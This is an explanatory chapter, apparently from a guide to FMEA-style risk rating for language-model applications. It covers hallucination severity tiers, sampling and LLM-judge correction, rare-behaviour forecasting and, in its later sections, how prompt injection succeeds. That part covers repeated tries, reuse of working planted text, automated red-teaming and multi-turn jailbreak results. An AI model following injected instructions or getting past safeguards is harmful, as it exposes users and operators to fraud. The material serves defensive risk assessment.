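*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores medical answers for language that could plausibly lead to harm if someone acted on it, such as treatment instructions, regardless of whether the answers are accurate. Because a correct instruction can score highly, these scores can't replace severity ratings, but they could help a team find the sentences that most need a severity rating.

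### An audit of orthodontic answers

Rating severity by what a reader would do with the text can change the results a great deal. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five language models and sorted the 500 answers by what a clinician acting on them would do. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a nonexistent bracket system, to test whether the models would treat it as real.

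| Tier | What puts an answer in it | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical: could change treatment | An invented protocol, an outdated clinical claim or a wrong number | 65 (13.0%) |
| Operational: could waste time or money | An invented appliance | 98 (19.6%) |
| Epistemic: makes checking harder | An unverified citation or a misattributed finding | 420 (84.0%) |
| Any hallucination | | 449 (89.8%) |

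An answer can be in more than one tier. Nine in ten answers contained some hallucination, but only about one in eight contained anything that could change a patient's treatment. Citations account for most of the difference. Of the 449 answers, 78 counted as hallucinations only because a database request had failed and left a citation unchecked. If those 78 are not counted as hallucinations, the overall rate falls to 74.2%. A program also flagged 53 answers for numbers without a source, but Allaf and Ozcan judged only nine of them to contain a wrong value.

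The differences between the models shrink at the clinical tier as well:

| Model | Any hallucination | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

The gap narrows from 27 percentage points to 6. The 27-point gap mostly reflects how the models cite. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, 48.9% of which had no record in the databases, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, of which 15.8% had no record. A hospital that chose a model by its overall hallucination rate would largely be choosing by citation habits.

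Allaf and Ozcan found no significant difference between any two models at the clinical tier after correcting for multiple comparisons. The models may still differ in safety, because a test with 100 questions had only a 56% chance of detecting a 6-point gap. Allaf and Ozcan also write that the two measures rank the models differently, but only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places.

The 13% figure depends heavily on where the authors drew the line between tiers. They did this after the main analysis, and no outside clinician rated the answers. They put invented appliances below the clinical tier, reasoning that looking for one wastes time but doesn't change the treatment. They concede that a clinician who chose a non-existent device over a suitable one would be making a clinical error. Moving invented appliances into the clinical tier raises the figure to 24.8%, and the broadest of the six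 definitions they tried gives 43.6%. The overall hallucination rate is still about twice that.

The 13% does not show how often such errors happen in practice, either. The benchmark was a stress test, and 60 of the 65 answers in the clinical tier came from questions with an invented element. Of the 275 answers to the other questions, 5 (1.8%) were in that tier. The coding rules exaggerate this contrast, since an answer could count as inventing a protocol only if the question contained something invented. The models also answered each question only once and, unlike the retailer's assistant, had no documents to consult.

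The audit is a good reason to split "hallucination" on the worksheet by what the model invents. An orthodontist would respond differently to a false protocol, a false appliance and a false citation, so the team can rate the severity of each without listing every possible use. A false citation may matter more for detection (D) than for severity. It rarely changes the treatment by itself, but the reader can't use it to check the rest of the answer and is therefore more likely to miss other errors.

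### Two ratings for one answer

Suppose the support assistant tells a customer they have 60 days to return a $120 pair of boots, when the real limit is 30 days and none of the documents supplied to the assistant mention 60. On a hypothetical severity scale, 2 is an inconvenience, 4 is a loss of up to $200, 6 is a loss of up to $1,000, 8 is a larger loss, and 10 is a serious injury. The occurrence rating is 3, which corresponds to about 20 such answers a month, and the hypothetical detection rating is 6.

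| Rule | Use that the team rates | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action of a reasonable reader | The customer keeps the boots past day 30 and can't return them, losing $120 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 72 |
| Worst credible use | The organiser of a walking club orders 12 pairs to try on, misses the deadline and loses $1,440 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |

If the team acts on every RPN above 100, whether the problem gets fixed depends on which rule it uses to rate severity. The worst-use rating would also call for attention under the radiotherapy task group's rule, which applies to any severity of 8 or more.

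The 144 is misleading, though, because it combines the severity rating for a bulk buyer's loss with the occurrence rating for all false promises about returns. If one false promise in 1,000 goes to a bulk buyer, that loss happens about once every four years. Its occurrence rating would then be 1 and its RPN 48, lower than the RPN for the ordinary customer.

The team can avoid this mismatch by naming the assumed use in the effect column and rating how often the failure leads to that use. Here the order system shows how many pairs a customer has bought, so bulk orders can have their own row, with a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 1.

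## Estimating how often a deployed model hallucinates or produces harmful output

A team with a live assistant doesn't have to guess its occurrence ratings. It can sample conversations, count the failures and work out a rate. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines that rate formally. Let H(M, x) be 1 if model M hallucinates on input x, and 0 if it doesn't. The hallucination rate is the expected value of H, meaning its long-run average, over the distribution X of inputs that the model receives:

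R(M) = E[H(M, x)], with x drawn from X

If the model can give different answers to the same input, the average also covers those answers. The rate of harmful output is defined the same way, with H equal to 1 when an answer breaks a written rule.

### The same model on different questions

Because X is part of the definition, a model has no single hallucination rate. Suppose the support assistant's conversations divide as follows (all figures invented):

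| Topic | Share of conversations | Conversations with an unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking an order | 70% | 1% |
| Returns and refunds | 25% | 6% |
| Items the policy doesn't mention | 5% | 16% |

The overall rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 6% + 0.05 × 16% = 3.0%. In January, when customers return presents, the shares shift to 40%, 50% and 10%, and the rate rises to 5.0% even though the model hasn't changed. A test set with the three topics in equal shares would give 7.7%.

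The gap between test results and ordinary use can be far larger, because developers often build test sets from cases that earlier models got wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies broke the harassment policy in deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.056% of turns would break it in conversations resembling ordinary use, a rate about 300 times lower. The first rate scores 10 on the radiotherapy occurrence scale, and the second scores close to 3.

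To get the lower figure, OpenAI took anonymized conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, regenerated the last reply with GPT-5.5 and labelled the new replies automatically. The estimate leaves out the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expects a lower rate in actual use. OpenAI calls the method experimental. When it regenerated GPT-5.4's own replies the same way, the rates didn't match those in the live data, and it says the biases are sometimes significant.

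OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning that error rates on hard examples don't represent average traffic. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. A team can't turn that 4.2% into an occurrence rating without knowing which questions OpenAI asked and what it counted as one hallucination.

### Claims, replies, conversations and customers

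A team can divide failures by the number of claims, replies, conversations or customers. Suppose each factual claim by the support assistant has a 0.2% chance of being unsupported, a reply contains five claims, a conversation contains three replies, and a regular customer has four conversations a year. If the errors are independent, the rates are:

| Counted per | Share with at least one unsupported claim | Occurrence rating (radiotherapy scale) |
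|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.2% | 6 |
| Reply | Just under 1% | 7 |
| Conversation | 3.0% | 9 |
| Customer, over a year | 11% | 10 |

The errors are the same in every row, so a worksheet that gives an occurrence rating without its denominator is hard to use. (In an agent workflow the whole task is a further possible denominator.)

Real errors aren't independent, and teams can't convert one rate into another this easily. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, compares four models on two denominators:

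| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with at least one major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

If errors in gpt-5-thinking's claims were independent, roughly 29% of its responses would contain a wrong claim. Only 4.8% contained a major error. Either most of the wrong claims were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses, and these two explanations would lead to different rows in an FMEA worksheet. Measuring errors by claim or by response also changes which of the two older models looks better, since o3 has a slightly lower rate of wrong claims than GPT-4o but a higher rate of responses with a major error.

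The size of an improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. Compared with GPT-4o, which OpenAI describes as its predecessor, gpt-5-main had a share of wrong claims about a quarter lower and 44% fewer responses with a major error. GPT-5.5 improved more per claim than per response. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

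Some benchmarks calculate a "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, gets 45 wrong and declines 5 then has a rate of 90%.

Conversations are probably the best denominator for the support assistant's wrong policy answers, since a customer who hears the same wrong deadline three times in one chat loses only one refund. For the refund tool, the team should use refund calls as the denominator.

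### Reading 400 conversations

Suppose the team draws 400 conversations at random from the month's 50,000. Staff read them all and find 12 with an unsupported answer. (These figures are also invented.) The estimated rate is 12/400 = 3.0%, or about 1,500 conversations a month.

Another sample of 400 might have contained 8 or 17. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% range of 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 860 to 2,600 conversations a month. On the radiotherapy scale, the low end is rated 8 and the high end 10. Reading 1,600 conversations and finding the same 3.0% would narrow the range to 2.3% to 4.0%, which is entirely within rating 9.

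A random sample also contains few uncommon cases. About 20 of the 400 conversations would concern items that the policy doesn't mention, and about three of those would contain a failure. If that topic has its own row, the team should sample extra conversations about it, then weight the topic back down to 5% when calculating the overall rate.

If staff read 400 conversations and find no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.75%. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − r)^400, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.75%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A rate of 0.75% would still mean 375 failures a month and an occurrence rating of 7. To justify a rating of 1, which stands for 0.01%, staff would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding a failure, so 400 are not enough.

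### When a model does the reading

Reading conversations takes staff time, so teams often hand the job to a model judge. A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. The flags are therefore a mixture:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

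Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge, instead of staff, flagged the 12 conversations. If its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.99, the estimated true rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 2.5%. About eight of the flags are real, four are false alarms, and the judge has missed two failures. If the specificity is 0.97, the estimate is zero, because the judge would raise 12 false alarms on 400 flawless conversations. Lowering the specificity by two percentage points therefore changes the retailer's estimate from more than 1,200 failures a month to none.

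A rise in a model's measured rate of harmful output can be a false alarm. GPT-5.5 had a 13.2% failure rate on OpenAI's test for hateful content, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policy allows such translations.

The usual remedy is to have people label some answers and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this comparison. Suppose staff label 200 conversations as sound and 50 as faulty, and the judge passes 198 of the sound ones and catches 40 of the faulty ones. The corrected rate is still about 2.5%, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 5.7%, which is wider than when staff read the 400 conversations themselves.

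Running the judge on more conversations narrows the interval only slightly. If it checked all 50,000 and flagged the same 3.0%, the interval would still run from 0 to 4.1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity, which was estimated from 200 labelled conversations. When failures are rare, nearly all the answers the judge checks are sound, so a team should devote most of its labelling effort to sound answers, even though it is looking for faulty ones.

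### A judge checked by radiologists

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, tested three models on questions that patients might ask about their scans. They wrote ten types of question for each of 200 radiology reports, and each model answered every question twice, once with the report alone and once with the patient's details added. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the 12,000 answers. The table gives the share that it marked as inaccurate, ambiguous or incomplete for four of the ten types:

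| Type of question | Grok | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a term means | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Summary of the report | 4.8% | 11.5% | 26.8% |
| Details of a finding | 8.5% | 10.8% | 31.5% |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | 8.0% | 7.5% | 37.8% |
| All ten types | 5.1% | 6.2% | 16.1% |

A team that tested these models only on medical terms would have little reason to prefer one over another. The overall rates also depend on the study's equal mix of question types. In 200 Reddit posts by patients, four types made up 75.9% of the questions, and GPT-4o mini did better on those four than on the rest. Its overall rate falls from 16.1% to about 14% when the results are weighted to match that share, assuming the types within each group are equally common.

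All these figures are based on the judge's verdicts. Radiologists checked 1,200 of the answers, and four radiologists settled the final scores together. The judge flagged 121 answers, but the radiologists found only 34 failures. The judge caught 22 of those failures (sensitivity 0.65) and wrongly flagged 99 of the 1,166 sound answers (specificity 0.92). It therefore overstated the failure rate, giving 10.1%, more than three times the radiologists' 2.8%.

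Agreement is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. Shin and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the final scores 90.5% of the time, but a judge that passed every answer would have agreed 97.2% of the time. The final scores also aren't fully independent of the judge, because the radiologists read its reasoning before settling disputed cases.

This check can't be used to correct the rate for each model. The judge wrongly flagged 8.5% of sound answers in the checked sample but flagged only 5.1% of all Grok's answers, so the correction formula gives Grok a negative failure rate. It also gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a negative rate. Most likely, the judge raises false alarms more often for some models' answers than for others, in which case one correction can't work for all three models. The ranking by question type is somewhat more reliable, at least for GPT-4o mini, because an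 8.5% false-alarm rate can't explain a jump from 2.3% to 37.8% unless the judge is much stricter about some types of question.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) summarizes a judge's accuracy by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mistake in the judge's estimated error rates. On biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. When Fiedler used a shared correction to compare the two models on biology, one result ranked them in the wrong order with apparent confidence. He recommends checking J separately for each model before trusting a corrected rate. In the radiology study, J was about 0.56 for the three models combined, compared with 0.79 for the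 retailer's better judge.

### Failures too rare to sample

A failure can be too rare to appear in a sample of 400 conversations and still have a substantial chance of happening in a month. If each conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous reply, a sample of 400 will almost certainly contain none, but a month of 50,000 conversations has a 39% chance of containing at least one.

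Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from a small sample by measuring how close each query comes to producing the failure. A model that refuses a request 99 times may comply on the hundredth. They call the probability that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular text.
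2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives the score that the riskiest of n queries should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. The largest values drawn from many distributions end up following one of three patterns, and under one of them, the Gumbel, this relationship is approximately linear. The projected probabilities p₁, …, pₙ then give the chance of at least one failure in n conversations, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

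For the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The average error for the riskiest query was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is much safer than the 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

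Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because it takes little computation. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in three out of four cases they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

A tenfold error matters a good deal on a worksheet because it is the difference between a 1 and a 4 on the radiotherapy scale. A forecast that could be three points off is still better than a 1 entered only because nobody has seen the failure yet.

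The harder problem is that the mix of queries can change. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same source and didn't test the effect of such a change. The retailer's forecast from October conversations may therefore be inaccurate in January. It would not apply to rates under attack, because an attacker chooses the inputs.

### What doctors report about AI scribes

Users of live products also send in reports, but these are of little help in estimating a failure rate. For example, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed feedback from a large US hospital system on AI scribes, which listen to medical visits and write the notes. Between June 2024 and October 2025, doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 visits, or 0.93%. The paper excluded 77 comments as unrelated to safety. Of the remaining 390, the largest group (72) concerned medication,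 such as a misspelled drug or a wrong dose.

The 0.93% rate, which would score a 7 on the radiotherapy scale, measures only how often doctors commented. Of the 470 doctors, 415 left no feedback, while one left 151 comments. If the 55 who commented saw an average number of patients, they commented on about 8% of their visits, which would score a 10. Dai and colleagues point out that even these doctors may have corrected some errors without mentioning them. Hose and colleagues tested a note-writing tool on simulated visits and found six errors per visit, so the absence of a comment is weak evidence that a note was right.

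Healthcare Dive describes a 2026 study in which graders compared notes from 11 commercial AI scribes with notes by 18 clinicians. The AI scribes scored lower on all ten aspects of quality, with some of the largest gaps in thoroughness and organization. These scores can help a hospital decide whether to buy a scribe, but they don't translate into an occurrence rating.

Reports become more useful once a team has also audited a random sample. Suppose 60 of the retailer's customers complain about a wrong policy answer in a month when the team estimates from its sample that there were 1,500 such answers. About 4% of these failures then led to a complaint. If complaints rise to 120 the next month, something has probably changed, and the team can take another sample to find out what.

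### After a model update

R(M) describes one model, so when the model changes, the old rate no longer applies. The change may not be obvious from the name. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two by month of release. A worksheet should record the exact version and date beside each occurrence rating.

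A newer model can be worse than its predecessor in some categories. On OpenAI's difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 failed less often than GPT-5.4 on harassment (17.8% against 21.0%) but more often on extremism (7.5% against 0%). OpenAI says that most of the declines in performance across categories weren't statistically significant, but a test that is too small can miss a real decline.

Changing the model's input can also invalidate a rating. When Shin and colleagues added the patient's age, sex, race and insurance to the radiology report, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But 317 of 6,000 answers went from adequate to inadequate, so about 270 must have gone from inadequate to adequate. Some of these changes may be noise in the judge's scores. In one case, though, Grok had correctly answered that the report didn't confirm a rib fracture. After the patient's age, 87, was added,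 it described how such a fracture heals. A team that checked only overall accuracy could miss out-of-date ratings in individual rows of its worksheet.

A second sample of the same size may be too small to detect a change. If the retailer finds 12 failures in 400 conversations before an update and 20 in 400 afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 5%, the retailer would need about 1,500 conversations from each version.

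A team can start estimating an updated model's failure rate before release by using OpenAI's approach of taking recent conversations and regenerating the last reply with the new model. Both versions then answer the same questions, so a change in the mix of customers can't distort the comparison. The method doesn't capture how a conversation would have developed if the new model had also written the earlier replies, so the team should still sample live conversations after the switch. If the team uses a model judge, people will also need to label a fresh batch of answers, because the judge may grade the new model more or less accurately than the old one.

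## Rating prompt injection when an attacker chooses the input

The 400 conversations that the retailer's staff read came from customers who wanted help with an order. The team can use them to estimate reasonably well how often the assistant invents a returns deadline, but can learn very little from them about prompt injection. If none contains an attack, the team knows only that attacks were rare last month.

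Engineers designed occurrence ratings for wear and accident. The rate at which a bearing wears out doesn't depend on how much damage its failure would cause. An attacker, by contrast, looks for an input that makes the system fail, reuses it once it works, and tries something else when a new control blocks it. Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues (2014), in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, compare the attacker to the random event that makes a component fail, but with a motive and an objective. The number of attacks also depends on how well they work, because more people will try if they hear that the assistant pays out.

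### Attempts, single tries and persistent attackers

Since injection is a cause of several failure modes, its occurrence rating should reflect how often it arises and leads to a failure. That depends on three quantities:

- The attempt rate is how often somebody tries an attack.
- The single-try success rate is the share of tries that work.
- The persistent success rate is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of tries.

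The attempt rate has to come from live systems. Schmittner and colleagues describe an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro put three decoy industrial systems online and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days, after filtering out automated ones. A retailer could similarly set up a decoy assistant. The two success rates usually come from tests in which people or programs attack the system.

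If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the persistent success rate over k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The attacker's chances pass 50% on the 69th try.

An attack success rate of 1% is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives that figure for a test against an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. Anthropic explains that in its browser tests the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and that the rate is a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. The 1% therefore appears to be the success rate per attempt, and reading it as the share of attackers who get through would badly underestimate the risk.

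Suppose the retailer's assistant faces 100 tries in a month, each with a 1% chance of producing an unearned refund (invented figures). The team should expect one success, whether 100 people try once each or one person tries 100 times. But someone who succeeds on their only try gets one refund, while an attacker who succeeds on the 60th try can send the same text 40 more times, and most of those may work too. Text planted in a public page can also reach many users through any agent that reads the page. One success a month could therefore become dozens without any change in the model.

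### Success rates published in 2026

Some developers now publish success rates by number of tries. The table shows results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it released with the model in July 2026. The last column is calculated from the single-try rate.

| Model | One try | Within 15 tries | If 15 tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
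| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

On the radiotherapy occurrence scale, prompt injection against Opus 5 would rate a 6 if the attacker gets one try and a 9 if the attacker gets 15. A worksheet should therefore list the number of tries beside any injection rating.

The benchmark covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other developers. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested the other models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

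In a comparison of four developers' safety documents from June 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record with reports on 78 model releases, now provides some of the missing figures. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

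### Why the tries aren't independent

All three models in the table did better over 15 tries than they would have if the tries were independent. The gap can be much larger over more tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

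The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack's average success rate per try across ten scenarios is 1%. If every scenario has a rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 tries at each should break about six of the ten. If one scenario has a rate of 10% and the rest can't be broken, the attacker will break only one.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on operating a computer through its screen resembled the second case. An automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the tries worked. That is about 15 successes, all in one scenario. If each try had independently had the average chance of working, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios. In the coding tests, 0.56% of tries worked and the attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios, compared with the 27 expected if tries were independent. The average is therefore a poor basis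 for an occurrence rating. A team with results like the computer-use ones should give the weak scenario its own row, with a single-try rate of about 7.5%.

Assuming independence can also understate the risk, because attackers learn. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on a fixed list of known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to find injection weaknesses and improve its attempts as it goes. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded on a small share.

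Tests by the network equipment company Cisco suggest a similar effect in conversations where the user is the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 rose about ninefold, to nearly 25%, when the attacker could continue the conversation. Cisco made nearly 7,000 such attacks in about 1,400 conversations. If that means five tries per conversation, and each try independently had the single-prompt success rate, only about 13% of conversations would be expected to succeed. But attacks on Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in long conversations than on single prompts. Extra tries can't reduce an attacker's chances, so the two tests must have used different attacks, and the comparison is only suggestive.

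The failure rate on a single try depends on the attacker as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attempts, compared with 3.1% on the benchmark in Anthropic's card. The tests differ in several ways, and OpenAI trains its models, including Sol, on GPT-Red's attacks. The two rates would score 3 and 9 on the radiotherapy scale.

Most real attackers have a harder time than those in Anthropic's adaptive tests, because they can't practise on the exact scenario and repeated tries make detection more likely. The retailer could block an account after a few suspicious messages, which would make the 15-try rate more relevant than the 200-try rate, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

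### Rating exposure and effort instead of frequency

Without data on how often attacks occur, a team can rate how exposed the system is and how much effort an attack takes. To rate exposure, the team asks who can supply text that the model reads. Injection through product reviews gets a higher rating than injection through the returns policy, because anyone can write a review but only staff can edit the policy.

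An attacker's effort can be measured in tries or money. Suppose each try costs 10 cents and a success brings in a $120 refund (both figures are invented). If the tries are independent, an attacker with a 1% success rate needs an average of 100 tries, or $10, per success. At 0.2% the average cost is $50, and at 0.05% it is $200, which is more than the refund. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a widely usable jailbreak, a way to get a model to drop its refusals, between about $58 and more than $14,200, depending on the model.

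The drawback is that the effort an attack requires can drop suddenly. Once somebody publishes a working attack, others can copy it with almost no work. An estimate of profit also leaves out people who attack for amusement or to embarrass the company.

### Adding the attacker to the worksheet

Schmittner and colleagues' solution is Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA), which keeps the FMEA worksheet and adds rows for attacks. These rows replace the failure cause with a vulnerability, which a threat agent such as a hacker or an insider exploits. The threat mode is the way security fails, such as disclosure of restricted data, and the threat effect is the consequence for the system.

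Attack probability is the sum of four ratings, each from 1 to 3. The last two columns show example ratings for invented attackers of the support assistant.

| Factor | Rated 1 | Rated 3 | Curious customer | Fraud ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Opportunity target | Main target | 1 | 3 |
| Capabilities | Low | High | 1 | 3 |
| Reachability | No network | Public network | 3 | 3 |
| Unusualness | Restricted technology | Standard technology | 3 | 3 |
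| Total | | | 8 | 12 |

(The name of the last factor is confusing, since a more unusual system gets a lower number.)

FMVEA requires the team to identify who would attack and what weakness they would use, which an ordinary worksheet leaves out. But none of the four factors in its total covers how well the model resists an attack, which is the most useful measurement available for a language-model application. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a less robust relative of Sol, would get the same total, although attackers succeeded within 15 tries 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against Luna.

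The totals may not separate the rows much either. Schmittner and colleagues tried the method on a test stand for engines, with four threats and two kinds of attacker, and all eight totals fell between 7 and 9 on a scale from 4 to 12. They concede that nobody has calibrated the totals against failure probabilities. A total of 8 therefore isn't equivalent to an occurrence rating of 8, and a team can't rank attacks and ordinary failures in one list. The method also handles one cause at a time and can miss an attack with several stages. The ratings need frequent updates because attackers' methods and knowledge change.

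### Setting occurrence to 10

A simpler approach is to assume that an attacker will eventually succeed, give every injection row an occurrence of 10, and rank the rows by severity and by how well the controls work. OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved lends this some support (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*).

The headline of that article refers to a test of Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with ten tries at each. Without added safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used extended reasoning. Even with no successful attacks, the first test doesn't justify an occurrence rating of 1. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the team could be 95% confident only that attackers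 would break fewer than about 2.3% of such scenarios.

Setting O to 10 for injection rows can distort priorities when a team ranks them with ordinary rows. In the earlier invented example, planted text caused 10 wrongful refunds a month and the model's own false claims caused 20. If both rows have a severity of 4 and a detection rating of 6, occurrence ratings of 2 and 3 give them RPNs of 48 and 72. Setting O to 10 for the attack raises its RPN to 240, so the team would deal with it before a problem that currently causes twice as many wrongful refunds. Switching to a more robust model wouldn't lower the attack's RPN either, because O would stay at 10.

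The team can avoid the first problem by ranking the injection rows in a separate list, where a constant O doesn't affect the order. It should also rate detection with an attacker in mind. A customer who gets a wrong deadline by accident may complain, but an attacker who gets a refund won't, and may try to keep the conversation looking normal.

### Doing without probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, propose leaving probabilities out of risk analysis. The conventional method lists every possible adverse event, multiplies each event's yearly frequency by its consequence and adds up the results. Gutfraind and Bier argue that this is impractical for language-model applications, especially against attackers who adapt, because nobody can list all the events or estimate their frequencies.

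They offer a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine, military science and other fields, in five overlapping classes:

- structural strategies, such as separating parts so that damage can't spread
- reactive strategies, such as early warning and rapid response
- formal methods for finding risks, including FMECA
- strategies against adaptive adversaries, such as deception
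- strategies for planning over several stages, such as building a series of prototypes.

Including FMECA makes sense, since a team can still list failure modes and effects without giving each one a frequency.

One structural strategy for the retailer might be to deny the component that reads product reviews access to the refund tool. Another would be to pay refunds only to the card used for the order and cap them at the price paid. Both would help however often attackers try, and the cap would limit the severity of attacks nobody has thought of yet.

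The evidence that the catalogue helps is thin. In an earlier project on hallucination, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the system in question. The developers had already considered or used another 31%. That project didn't cover attacks, and a judgement that a strategy is promising is much weaker evidence than a drop in failures.

Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can create new failure modes, as happened in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. They also expect teams to return to using frequencies as data accumulate. Until then, the retailer cannot tell from the catalogue whether to build the refund cap or separate the components first. To decide, the team still needs severity ratings and some estimate of how well each measure would work.

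## Crediting content filters and grounding checks

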